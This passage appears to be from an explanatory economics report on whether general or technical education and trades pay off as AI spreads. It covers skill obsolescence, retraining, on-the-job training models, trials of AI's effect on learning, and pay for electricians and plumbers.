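The sum includes every skill the advertisements mention. For example, if the share of advertisements asking for the programming language Python rose from 5% to 35%, and the share asking for the animation software Flash fell from 20% to zero, these two skills would add 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 to the score.

Deming and Noray found that nearly half of the advertisements for computing and mathematical jobs in 2019 listed at least one skill that had been rare or unknown in 2007. In education and law, fewer than a fifth did. About 16% of the computing and mathematical advertisements from 2007 listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019. They also scored degree subjects by how much skill requirements had changed in the jobs that recent graduates held. Computer science scored 4.06 and engineering 3.52, compared with 2.69 for history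 and 1.84 for education.

Skill requirements keep changing after entry level. In computing and engineering, about 41% of job advertisements asked for new skills, both for beginners and for people with 12 years' experience. In other fields, the share was 29% for beginners and 24% for people with four or more years of experience.

Deming and Noray's model treats pay as a race between learning and obsolescence:

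pay in year t = w × [H + (t − 1)a] × (1 − Δ)ᵗ⁻¹

Suppose a worker leaves college with 10 units of skill, learns 1 more each year and earns a fixed wage per unit of useful skill. After ten years, the worker has learned 20 units in total. If 2% of the job's tasks are new each year, about 16.3 of those units are still useful, and pay has grown by 63%. If 6% are new, only about 10.8 are still useful, and pay has grown by 8%.

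Pay in the American Community Survey seemed to match this model. Between 2009 and 2017, young graduates in computer science and engineering earned about 45% more than graduates in a mix of other subjects, including humanities and education. By age 50, the advantage was 33%. For business graduates, it fell from about 38% to 20%.

The decline was confined to technical jobs. Computer science and engineering graduates who worked in other occupations saw their advantage grow with age. Graduates of other subjects who worked in computing or engineering started with a premium of about 40%, which halved within a decade. A technical degree might therefore keep its value even when the premium for working in a technical job shrinks.

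A sudden loss of demand for a skill does not always lower pay. Deming and Noray cite Horton and Tambe's study of what happened after Apple announced it would stop supporting Flash. Demand for Flash skills collapsed, but programmers quickly learned other tools, so the collapse did not lower their wages.

### Why the decline may be an illusion

The American Community Survey interviews each person once, so Deming and Noray had to compare 50-year-olds with different people who were 25. If engineers born in 1965 earn 30% more than other graduates throughout their careers, and engineers born in 1990 earn 45% more throughout theirs, this comparison would show the earnings advantage shrinking with age even though no engineer's advantage shrank.

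| Year of birth | Advantage at 25 | Advantage at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 30% (in 1990) | 30% (in 2015) |
| 1990 | 45% (in 2015) | 45% (in 2040) |

A survey in 2015 would find an advantage of 45% among 25-year-olds and 30% among 50-year-olds. Engineers would appear to lose a third of their advantage as they age, even though every engineer in the example keeps all of it.

In the US Census Bureau working paper *College Majors and Earnings Growth*, Choi, Kinsler and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by following the same people over time. They linked the survey to employers' pay records from 27 states, which cover about 65% of American workers, and had an average of 18 years of earnings for each person. They found that pay in engineering and computer science grew at least as fast as pay in a group of other subjects that includes humanities, education and psychology.

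In their March 2025 draft, Choi and colleagues first used one year of pay per person, as Deming and Noray had done, and found that engineers and computer scientists fell behind by about 16.5 log points between ages 23 and 50. Adding the same people's pay from other years shrank the decline to 3.2 log points, which was no longer statistically significant. When they compared each person only with that person's own earlier pay, engineers and computer scientists moved slightly ahead.

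The apparent decline in business graduates' relative pay had another cause. When young, they are more likely than others to work all year, so their early annual pay looks high. Adjusting for this reduced their relative loss by age 50 from 15.8 to 4.1 log points. The 2025 draft concluded that business graduates' pay keeps up too, but the abstract of the 2026 version makes this claim only for engineering and computer science.

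The initial advantage of technical graduates was larger among people born after 1980 than in earlier cohorts. Selection may be part of the reason, since the share of graduates from the 100 most selective American colleges who studied engineering or computer science rose from 12.6% in 1992 to 20.2% in 2019. The mix of courses has also changed, with more students in computing and fewer in general, electrical or mechanical engineering.

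In a study that follows the same people for decades, each engineer's advantage would grow with age if technical skills became more valuable to everyone, even if ageing itself had no effect. Choi and colleagues let the advantage vary by calendar year, and the results barely changed. No method can completely separate the effects of age, calendar year and birth year, because a person's age is always the current year minus the year of birth. But the Texas records used by Andrews, Imberman and colleagues (2024) also show faster pay growth in engineering and business than in the liberal arts.

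The Census Bureau paper is more convincing on pay because it uses observed pay growth, which Deming and Noray had to infer. It does not overturn their finding that technical skills change quickly. The pay records do not list occupations, so Choi and colleagues could not check whether technical graduates leave fast-changing jobs as they get older. Some probably move into management while others keep learning new tools, and either could keep their pay growing.

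If pay grows at the same rate after both kinds of degree, a hypothetical technical graduate who starts on $50,000 stays about 14% ahead of a general graduate who starts on $44,000. The record so far for American graduates therefore gives little support to the idea that a general degree overtakes an engineering degree in mid-career. The data are much less informative about apprenticeships, because everyone in them has a bachelor's degree.

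The European survey has the same weakness as Deming and Noray's data, because it compares older and younger men at one point in time. A 60-year-old metalworker in 1995 had trained in the 1950s, when his course may have included much less theory than a later apprentice's. Hanushek and colleagues allowed for changes in literacy scores and in the share of people who took each track, and they found the same pattern. This makes it less likely that differences between generations explain the whole pattern, but they acknowledge they can't rule that out.

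### Hanushek's case for education in the age of AI

In his September 2026 essay, Hanushek applies the adaptability argument to AI. He expects the most skilled people to both drive change and adapt to it, and so to increase their earnings lead over the least skilled. He calls the idea that education will lose value "quite wrong".

He also thinks vocational training offers little protection from AI, for two reasons. Machines may take over some of the jobs that people now recommend as safe, such as welding and long-distance trucking, leaving the people who trained for them with few other skills. And he expects graduates to keep earning substantially more than people without degrees, as they have for decades.

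Hanushek's essay relies on evidence that the United States has rewarded skill more than almost any other developed country, and on estimates of what test scores have been worth in earnings. By those estimates, today's average student will earn 8% less over a lifetime than one educated a decade earlier, because school achievement has fallen. He presents no data on pay or employment since AI came into use, or on what tradespeople earn.

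The past may be a poor guide here, because earlier technologies did not supply so much of what schools teach. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found a small fall in the return to schooling in occupations exposed to AI, which goes against his prediction.

The college wage premium also doesn't show that general education beats technical training, because it covers graduates of every subject and many of the people without degrees never trained for any occupation. His point about automation applies not only to welding but also to some office work that graduates do.

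Hanushek's case for better schools is stronger than his case against vocational ones. In earlier research, he and his colleagues did not reject vocational education, which they found did better than general education in Switzerland. They concluded that job training should not replace strong basic skills, and that countries with large vocational systems may need to do more to help older workers retrain.

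## Training and learning at work

The United States runs public programmes that pay for workers to retrain when their skills go out of date. People from jobs with high exposure to AI have earned more after such training, though trainees who aimed at highly exposed jobs gained less than others. People also learn much of their trade by working, and AI may make this harder by doing the simple tasks that beginners used to learn from. Both general and technical education depend on that early practice, because new history graduates and new engineers rely on a first employer to finish their training.

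### Retraining people from exposed jobs

Hyman and colleagues used 2012 to 2023 records from federal programmes that pay for job training, such as nursing degrees and data analysis courses. They compared each trainee with a similar person among the millions who received only job search help from the same system.

The researchers matched each trainee with someone who had left the programme in the same year and whose previous job was in the same broad occupational group and the same fifth of the ranking by AI exposure. Among those people, they chose the closest match on age, sex, race, education, receipt of benefits and location. This gave them 108,215 matched spells of training. Trainees and their matches had earned almost the same before the programme, even though the researchers had not matched them on earnings. Caseworkers decide who may train, so selection depends less on a worker's own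 ambition, but caseworkers may favour people they expect to do well.

The table shows how much more trainees earned per quarter than their matches in the nine months after the programme, in 2010 dollars.

| Trainees | Gain per quarter | Earlier pay per quarter | Gain as a share of earlier pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left a highly exposed job | $1,466 | $10,949 | 13% |
| Left a less exposed job | $1,945 | $9,680 | 20% |
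| Aimed at a highly exposed job | $1,039 | $11,530 | 9% |
| Aimed at a less exposed job | $2,272 | $9,340 | 24% |

Hyman and colleagues conclude that trainees who aimed at AI-intensive work gained 29% less than exposed workers who chose "more general training". "General" here refers to training that didn't deepen a person's skills for AI-exposed work. A course in nursing or truck driving could count, so the result doesn't necessarily favor general education.

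The 29% is the difference between $1,039 and $1,466, but the two groups behind those figures overlap, since someone who left one highly exposed job and aimed at another belongs to both. Comparing trainees only by the job they aimed at avoids the overlap and gives a larger gap of 54%, between $1,039 and $2,272. But people who aimed at exposed jobs had earned more to begin with, so the choice of target job may not explain the whole gap.

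The study classifies jobs as "AI-intensive" mainly by the older exposure score, which tends to be high for routine cognitive work, so the label does not mean that the job involves using AI. The result therefore suggests that retraining for such work paid less than retraining for other work, but it is not evidence that learning to use AI pays badly.

The main sample includes only people who had earnings in all three quarters before and after the programme. The gains therefore reflect higher pay among people who found work again and exclude any change in the chance of finding it. Adding people with no earnings barely changed the estimates. The researchers could follow people for only nine months, which is a more serious limit. Trainees from highly exposed jobs spent about two quarters longer in the programme than their matches. If that cost them two quarters' pay, or about $22,000, they would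 need almost four years of gains at $1,466 a quarter to make it up.

Most of the gains came from the latest years, when employers were short of workers. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a completed course is a more useful signal when firms have to consider people they would normally pass over. The same course could bring much smaller gains in a weak labour market.

People also moved into very different kinds of work. Paralegals often took other office jobs with high exposure to AI, such as handling insurance claims. Many customer service representatives became truck drivers or movers. Nursing assistants tended to gain by becoming registered nurses, which requires a licence, so part of their gain may come from the licence itself. Hyman and colleagues report results by exposure to AI and not by trainees' earlier education, so their results don't show whether people with a general education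 retrain more successfully than people with a technical one.

### What a short AI course is worth

Courses in using AI tools are a different and much shorter kind of training. In a 2026 experiment with 1,700 recruiters in the United States and Britain, Stephany and colleagues tested whether employers care about AI skills. According to SUFE's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages, job quality* (2026), a Shanghai university's copy of a World Economic Forum article, recruiters chose between two applicants whose CVs differed only in whether they listed AI skills. The applicant with AI skills was 8 to 15% more likely to get an interview, depending on the job. The advantage was larger when a certificate from a university or company backed up the claim, and AI skills partly made up for being older or having no advanced degree.

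This design is better than comparing people who use AI with people who don't, because the applicants differed only in whether they listed AI skills. But it measured interviews rather than hiring, and one applicant could gain only at the other's expense. If both had listed AI skills, each would have had an even chance. A certificate may therefore help the first people who get one much more than it helps people once it is common.

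The same article reports that, in a sample of more than 10 million British job advertisements, those asking for AI skills offered 23% more pay than comparable ones. The premium was 13% for a master's degree and 8% for a bachelor's. AI skills can include building AI systems as well as using them, and the people who build them usually have years of technical education, so these figures don't show that a few weeks of training raises pay by 23%. Jobs that ask for AI skills may also pay well for other reasons, as jobs that involved pencils did in Germany.

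Brosch and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mehmood and colleagues in which targeted training in an AI tool increased both how much people used the tool and how much it raised their productivity.

Stephany attributes the pay premium for AI skills to a shortage of people who have them, so it should shrink as more people learn them. It could shrink faster if the tools become easier to use. The extra pay in new technology-linked occupations seems to fade over decades, but skill in using one tool could lose its premium within a few years.

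A short-lived wage premium can still be worth having. If someone on $40,000 takes a course that raises pay by 23%, and the premium falls in equal steps to nothing after five years, the course brings in $27,600 in total, an excellent return on a few weeks of study. An 8% premium that lasted 40 years would bring in $128,000, but someone who earned it through a degree would have spent years without full pay. Comparing only the percentages leaves out how long each premium lasts and what it costs to earn.

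### How beginners pay for their training

In Becker's theory, workers pay for portable skills by accepting low wages while they learn. This works only if beginners produce something. Suppose a trainee's work is worth $50,000 a year and the time colleagues spend teaching costs $20,000. A firm can then pay the trainee $30,000 and break even. If AI takes over most of the trainee's tasks and the rest are worth $15,000, the firm breaks even only if the trainee pays it $5,000.

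Law firms show how employers used to pay for training. A firm could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review, according to *The AI Becker problem*, an article by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent. Those fees covered the cost of training before the lawyer could take the new skills to a rival.

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo model how on-the-job training changes when AI can do the trainees' work. Trainees have no money to pay for lessons and can't make a binding promise to pay later, so they work in exchange for training. The firm has a reason to teach slowly, because a trainee who already knows everything can leave.

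A simplified version shows how these two facts determine the length of training. Suppose trainees work for nothing, a fully trained worker produces Y a year, and everyone discounts the future at a rate r. A trainee who leaves early can earn only what they are able to produce at that point. To keep the trainee from leaving, the firm must teach fast enough for the trainee's output to grow at the rate r until it reaches Y. With T years of training, the trainee has to start at an output of Y × e^(−rT), and the firm's total gain in today's money is:

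T × Y × e^(−rT)

Longer training gives the firm more years of free work, but each year's work is worth less because the trainee starts at a lower level. The gain is largest when T is 1/r. The trainee then starts at Y/e, where e is Euler's number (about 2.718), or about 37% of a fully trained worker's output.

If AI can do a beginner's work by itself, the firm must teach the trainee enough to outperform AI before getting anything in return, and it has less knowledge left to trade for work. Garicano and Rayo therefore focus on the ratio of a fully trained worker's output to that of a beginner who only just outperforms AI. If this ratio is above e, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is lower, training gets shorter and may stop being worthwhile.

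The next table applies the simplified version with invented figures and a discount rate of 20%. Money is in thousands of dollars.

| Yearly output when fully trained | Output of a beginner who just outperforms AI | Ratio | Years of training | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 4 | 5.0 | 368 |
| 200 | 100 | 2 | 3.5 | 347 |
| 200 | 160 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 179 |
| 400 | 160 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 733 |

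Without AI, the firm would also gain 368. In the third row, AI can do nearly everything that a trained person does, so the gain falls by half and may no longer cover the time senior staff spend teaching. In the last row, AI is just as good at beginners' work but also doubles what an expert can produce, and training is worth twice as much as before. That ratio is below e, so a ratio above e is enough for training to survive but isn't necessary.

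In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes the outcome as a race between a rising floor, which is what AI produces alone, and a rising ceiling, which is what a firm's best-trained people produce with AI. A firm could compare the two to judge which is winning. The model treats all knowledge as one quantity, so it can't show whether trainees should arrive with a general or technical education. But it suggests that a profession can stop training newcomers while its experts are still very well paid.

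### Who learns from whom

AI could harm training even if firms hired as many beginners as before. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, considers an economy in which people work first as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert and ends up with that expert's level of skill. Production also needs routine tasks, some of which machines can do, and do better than novices. When machines take over more of these tasks, the best experts need fewer novices, and the novices they no longer need work for less skilled experts who could not previously afford them.

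Suppose an expert with a skill level of 100 trains ten novices, and AI reduces that number to six. The other four train under an expert with a skill level of 60. All ten still have jobs, and output rises at first because machines do the routine work better and another expert is now producing. But the average skill of the next generation falls from 100 to 84, and its members will later train novices of their own.

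Novices would pay to stay with the best experts if they could, since better training raises their future earnings. Ide assumes they have no savings and can't borrow, because a bank can't repossess know-how. At most, they can offer to work for free, and AI has made their work less valuable. In a version of the model without these limits, the best experts keep more of their novices.

The result reverses if AI saves experts enough time. If the best expert could run two projects with six novices each, twelve people would learn from that expert instead of ten. Ide thinks early evidence fits a loss of training places better than a gain, because employment of young workers has weakened in occupations exposed to AI. There are also anecdotal reports of graduates joining smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them. Nobody has yet followed enough of these graduates to find out whether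 they learn less there.

Real novices can also learn from colleagues, customers and now AI, and they don't simply copy one mentor's skill. Still, Ide identifies a loss that would be slow to show up in wages and job counts. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's productivity gains come mainly from experts who developed their judgement before AI existed. If beginners are learning less, firms may notice only when those experts retire.

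### What people can still do without AI

The most relevant trial of learning at work involved patent lawyers, who write the documents that define an invention and its legal protection. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that David Autor and six Google researchers followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months in 2025, and that 91 completed every stage. The researchers randomly chose which lawyers got a specialised AI tool, and training in how to use it, for both everyday work and the tests. In *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, Autor (2025) registered the plan in advance, which was to put twice as many lawyers in the AI group as in the control group.

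In the drafting test, lawyers worked from an inventor's notes and figures. Independent experts scored the drafts on qualities such as legal strength, technical accuracy and clarity, without knowing who had used AI. Lawyers with AI scored 0.34 standard deviations higher after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90. Junior lawyers improved more than senior ones, as less experienced people have in many trials of AI.

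The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter, reports that when lawyers corrected a patent draft without AI, those who had worked with it for the previous 90 days scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the control group. So using AI did not, on average, erode their skill. Senior lawyers scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors in the control group, while juniors showed no average gain but had more good results and more poor ones. Autor told Fortune that young professionals need to "beware of the illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

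The finding about juniors is uncertain because the sample was small. A Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), defines juniors as lawyers with less than seven years' experience and reports that only 24 of them did the test without AI, with 7 in the control group and 17 in the other. With groups this small, the margin of error is roughly 0.9 standard deviations in either direction, so the trial could have missed a gain as large as the seniors' or a decline. Google paid for the study and supplied the tool, though the result for juniors does not favor the tool.

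In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a clearer loss among programmers. They asked 52 regular Python users to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library new to all of them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on how the library works. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap that Shen and Tamkin put at 17%, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check what AI writes. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

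How much participants learned varied widely with how they used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted participants into six patterns of use.

| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
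| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are very small, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn. Participants were also told to finish as fast as possible, which is not how a good employer would introduce a new tool. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents that write code without waiting for questions, since users of the chat assistant at least had to think about what to ask.

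Bastani and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence on this point because they randomly assigned how pupils used AI. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints but withheld the answers, or without AI. Compared with practising without AI, practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the hint version. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, but pupils who had used the hint version showed no such drop, as The Slow Panic's *The apprenticeship cliff* also recounts.

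### Why the results differ

Prior knowledge helps people learn from AI because they can compare its suggestions with what they would have done. A senior patent lawyer who sees an unexpected phrase in a draft may recognise it as an improvement or a mistake, while a junior may accept it either way. But the knowledge apparently has to be about the specific task. More than half of Shen and Tamkin's programmers had been coding for at least seven years, and even in this group, those who used AI scored lower than those who did not. These programmers were new to the library they were using, whereas the senior lawyers already knew the work they were doing.

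This casts some doubt on the idea that a general ability to think is enough to learn from AI in any field, and it fits Willingham's view that people think best about subjects they know. A general education could still help by teaching habits such as asking why an answer works, but the trial with Turkish pupils suggests that software can enforce part of that habit by not giving the answer.

However, using AI early in a task isn't always harmful. Four law professors at the University of Minnesota ran a trial with about 100 law students, some of whom used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start and some only to edit their final work (Midwest Frontier AI describes the design). Students who used AI early surprised the researchers by doing better later, even without it, as Daniel Schwarcz explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. The early tasks included pulling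 together legal materials, and a good summary may have helped students understand the cases before they had to reason about them. Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) cautions that AI can do harm when it replaces careful reasoning, and that the trial's tasks were more structured than much legal work.

Results also depend on the timing and choice of test. The German IT apprentices, whose understanding did not suffer, took their test immediately and already knew the basics that a first-year apprentice would lack. Brosch and colleagues also cite a study of customer support agents who remained more productive during AI outages, which suggests that people can learn good practice by seeing enough examples. Customer support may suit this kind of learning because similar problems recur.

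Taken together, the trials give reason to worry about beginners who let AI produce answers in work they don't yet understand, but they don't support a general claim that AI stops people learning. The worry about beginners applies to a philosophy graduate learning to analyse data as much as to an engineer learning a new code library.

### Who pays when beginners produce less

Firms could deliberately preserve some practice for juniors. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) proposes assigning them some of the work that AI can't yet do, without AI's help, and accepting lower quality for now. The firm accepts the lower quality immediately, but a rival may hire the trained worker later, which is the problem Becker described. Juniors may also use AI despite being told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, at least a quarter of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway.

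Trainees could pay for their training by accepting low wages even after they are fully trained, but they would need a contract that stops them from leaving. Kellogg Insight lists government grants or loans as another option with a significant cost. A public loan would address the obstacle in Ide's model, where novices can't borrow to pay a good expert. Subsidizing every trainee place might help less, because in the model it matters where people train, not only how many places there are.

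Rayo would rather universities taught students enough to be immediately more useful than AI alone. He thinks this requires general principles that apply to many kinds of work, and says that people who learn them from several disciplines are better able to direct AI and judge its output. This is a direct argument for general education, but it is Rayo's opinion and does not follow from the model. A technical degree also teaches principles, and the patent trial suggests that people need a foundation in a field before AI helps them build lasting skill in it.

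Schools would also have to supply practice, which is harder than teaching principles. *The Capability Transfer* gives the example of historians, who learn by reconstructing a decision as it looked before anyone knew the outcome and comparing it with other decisions. A law school or an engineering course could use closed cases in the same way. Companies are trying something similar with simulated work. The Signal mentions schemes at the accounting firms KPMG and Deloitte, but the results published by early September 2026 covered only participants' satisfaction, not whether they did better at real work afterwards.

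Teaching students to reason may not raise their grades. In a trial with 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Italy, also described in The Signal, access to ChatGPT raised scores on a business case by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, from an average of 2.09 without it. Training in causal reasoning made students' ideas more varied but slightly lowered their scores. An employer who relied on those scores would favour students with access to ChatGPT over students trained in causal reasoning.

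Moving training from firms to schools would change who pays for it, and could lower the return to education even if the wage premium stayed the same. Suppose a graduate now needs an extra year of study to get the same $60,000 job, because the employer no longer trains beginners. If the year costs $15,000 in fees and $40,000 in lost pay, the graduate is $55,000 worse off, but the gap between graduates' and non-graduates' wages is unchanged. Apprentices would face a similar loss if they had to pay for a school course instead of earning a wage while they trained.

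## Hands-on trades and the effect of students' choices

Apprentice electricians and plumbers still earn a wage while they learn, and AI has not taken over the simple physical tasks they start with. Their trades are the technical training people most often recommend as a refuge from AI. Language models pose little threat to this work, but that doesn't mean high or rising pay, which also depends on demand for building work, progress in robotics and how many other students take the same advice.

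### What a language model can do for a plumber

A language model produces text and code, which can save an office worker time on most tasks but helps a tradesperson mainly with planning and paperwork. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' career guide *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* lists seven typical duties. AI could help a good deal with three of them: estimating costs, reading blueprints and building codes, and working out which materials a job needs. It might also suggest why a system is failing. Someone still has to install, test and repair the pipes, often in a tight space. Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed only if AI could halve the time it takes, and good advice about a leak doesn't halve the time needed to reach the pipe and replace it.

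In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own exposure ratings, which combine five earlier measures. The Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* warns that a low rating does not make an occupation safe from future technology and that the ratings are not wage forecasts. Most of the five measures cover only language models, and three of the five assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023, so a low rating gives a future electrician almost no information about the risk from robots.

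Occupations with the same rating can also have different prospects. TechInformed points out that web developers and customer service representatives both have very high exposure, yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects jobs for web developers to grow by nearly 4% by 2035 and jobs in customer service to fall by 5%. Pay also varies widely among hands-on jobs. According to the Bureau, median pay in May 2025 was $109,910 for people who install and repair lifts, $55,440 for roofers and $46,680 for construction labourers and helpers, compared with $50,980 for all occupations. Language models can't do any of these hands-on jobs, but far more people are able to carry building materials than to repair a lift.

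### Pay beside graduates' pay

The table compares two trades with American workers grouped by education. The electrician figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*, and the education figures come from the Bureau's *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey*, with weekly pay multiplied by 52.

| Group | Median yearly pay, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Electricians | $63,190 |
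| Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | $63,800 |
| Bachelor's degree, no higher degree | $82,100 |
| Associate (two-year) degree | $59,000 |
| High school only | $50,200 |

Graduates' median pay is about 30% higher than electricians'. The comparison is rough because the education figures cover only full-time workers aged 25 and over, while the trade figures include younger workers and apprentices but leave out the self-employed. The differences in age and hours probably make the trades look worse than they are. But most electricians are men, and the median for male graduates was higher than for graduates overall, at about $95,300. The graduates also include engineers and nurses, not just people with general degrees.

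Costs narrow the gap further. An electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years, with about 2,000 hours of paid work a year. If an apprentice averages $45,000 a year for four years while a student earns nothing and pays $40,000 in total fees, the apprentice ends up $220,000 ahead. If both then earn the medians in the table, the graduate makes about $18,900 more a year and needs nearly 12 years to catch up, or longer if later pay is discounted.

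There is little sign so far that being hard for AI to replace has raised tradespeople's pay nationally. Between May 2024 and May 2025, median pay rose by 1.3% for both electricians and plumbers, compared with 3.0% for all occupations. An influx of low-paid apprentices could have held down the median even if experienced workers got good raises. Still, if low exposure to AI were pushing up pay, pay in these trades should have risen faster than average.

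### Data centres and the work that would remain

Pay for some trades has risen much faster than average in the states building the most data centres, which house the computers that run AI. *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG on the 12 states with the most data-centre construction. Weekly pay for electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists in those states rose by nearly 7% a year between early 2024 and early 2026, compared with about 4% across all industries nationwide. In the first quarter of 2026, pay at electrical contractors working on non-residential buildings was 6.7% higher than a year earlier, compared with 2.6% at those working on homes, the widest gap since at least 2000.

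Some of that rise may reflect longer hours, since data-centre developers also pay for overtime. But The Texas Tribune quotes a builder who lost two lead electricians and several helpers to a site near Abilene that paid double what his subcontractors could. Oxford Economics' *US data centre construction boom drives cost pressures* also mentions reports of skilled workers doubling their wages by moving to such projects.

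A skill that pays double on one kind of project is a risky basis for a 40-year career. The Texas Tribune describes a large construction boom that tapers to a smaller and more specialised operating workforce. An electrician who doubled a $63,000 salary for three years would gain $189,000, but the return to the training would not rise permanently. The boom has not raised employment in every part of construction, and low exposure to AI has not protected workers in home building from job losses. In the year to November 2026, contractors working on homes cut 27,800 jobs while those working on other buildings added 80,600. Ken Simonson, an economist for the construction industry, told Osmonbekov that high mortgage rates and house prices explain most of the housing slump.

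The steadier demand comes from replacing workers who leave and maintaining existing buildings. The agency expects 72,700 openings for electricians each year until 2035, but only 75,900 additional jobs over the decade, or about 7,600 a year, so roughly nine in ten openings will come from people retiring or changing occupation. The share for plumbers is about 95% in the agency's projection for 2024 to 2034. Most of these openings would remain after the data-centre boom ended. They make work easier to find but don't by themselves raise pay, and an occupation that many people leave for other jobs isn't necessarily attractive.

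The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 9% more jobs for electricians by 2035 and, in an older projection, 4% more for plumbers. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) shows projected growth of 3.5% across all occupations and a 4.0% decline in office and administrative jobs. The electricians' advantage depends partly on AI, because the bureau expects data centres to increase demand for electricity and the power grid to need new equipment. Upgrading the grid should take longer than building any one data centre, but both could slow if companies invest less in AI. Plumbers depend more on repairs, and homeowners can't put off fixing a burst pipe for long.

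### Robots in factories and in old houses

Robots could end the protection that physical work now gives. Carmakers including Mercedes-Benz have tested humanoid robots on simple factory jobs, such as carrying parts to the production line. Engineers can also use general-purpose language models to plan a robot's actions from written instructions.

These trials suggest that some manual workers are at risk. Some jobs consist entirely of carrying and packing parts, and a factory can arrange its parts and lighting to suit a robot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics already expects automated machinery to reduce the number of production jobs slightly by 2035. "Hands-on" is too broad a category for career advice because it includes both packing parts and rewiring a hospital.

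A repair in an old house is harder to automate because it has many steps and each house is different. A robot that succeeded at each step 96% of the time would complete a 20-step repair without a failure only 44% of the time (0.96²⁰). At 99.5% per step, it would do so about 90% of the time. Robots can retry a failed step, but a mistake with a gas pipe or a live wire may not allow a second attempt.

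The Bureau of Labor Statistics' descriptions of the trades suggest where robots might arrive first. Wiring a new building is often less complicated than maintaining an old one, because electricians can reach the wires before the walls are closed. *Heating, Air Conditioning, and Refrigeration Mechanics and Installers* notes that technicians often work in cramped, very hot or very cold places, partly because the system they have come to fix has broken down. A data centre with thousands of identical racks is much closer to a factory than to a century-old house, so the best-paid electrical work of 2026 may be easier to automate than ordinary repairs.

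The effect on pay would depend on which tasks robots or AI took over, as in Autor and Thompson's account of expertise. A robot that pulled cable through ceilings would let electricians spend more of their time on fault-finding and design, and could raise their pay. AI that diagnosed faults and guided a helper through each repair could lower it, because people with less training could then do the work. This would require only a phone with a camera. Licensing would slow the shift to less-trained workers, since most American states require electricians and plumbers to hold a licence.

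For the next few years, trades whose work varies from site to site look well protected from robots. But a person who starts an apprenticeship at 18 in 2026 may work until the 2070s, and no current test can show what robots will be able to do for most of that time. This is one reason to take seriously Hanushek's doubt that vocational training offers a refuge, even though electrical work is a safer choice than the welding and long-distance trucking he mentions.

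### When high pay draws a crowd

Students' decisions can also undo a high return. Freeman (1976) explained swings in engineers' pay with a cobweb model. Students see high pay and enrol, but they qualify only years later, all at once, and their numbers push pay down. The next group sees low pay and stays away, which makes engineers scarce again.

A small invented example shows the mechanism. Pay is in thousands of dollars and the number of people qualifying is in thousands:

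pay = D − 2 × number qualifying

number in the next group = 20 + 0.4 × (pay − 60)

The strength of demand, D, starts at 100. At that level, 20,000 people qualify in each group, and pay stays at $60,000. A building boom then raises D to 110, and pay jumps to $70,000. Each group in the table chooses its training based on the previous group's pay.

| Group | Pay when they chose | Number qualifying | Pay when they qualify |
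|---|---|---|---|
| First | $70,000 | 24,000 | $62,000 |
| Second | $62,000 | 20,800 | $68,400 |
| Third | $68,400 | 23,360 | $63,280 |

The first group expected $70,000 and got $62,000. Pay keeps swinging by smaller amounts until it settles at about $65,600. If students reacted more strongly, with 0.6 instead of 0.4, the swings would grow, and pay would drop to $58,000 and then climb above $72,000.

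The outcome is worse if the increase in demand is temporary. If the boom ends before the first group qualifies, D returns to 100 and 24,000 people compete for the old amount of work. Their pay is $52,000, less than before the boom. Someone who starts a four- or five-year apprenticeship in 2026 because of data-centre wages runs this risk.

The model assumes that students cannot look ahead, which is an exaggeration. Ryoo and Rosen (2004) studied the engineering market assuming that students weigh their future career prospects, and found that enrolment responds strongly to market conditions. If students in the example correctly foresaw the overcrowding, the right number would enrol at once and pay would go straight to $65,600. Entry to apprenticeships is also limited because nobody can start one without an employer or sponsor willing to train them. This limit protects the pay of people already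 in the trade but makes it harder for others to get in.

### What students have chosen so far

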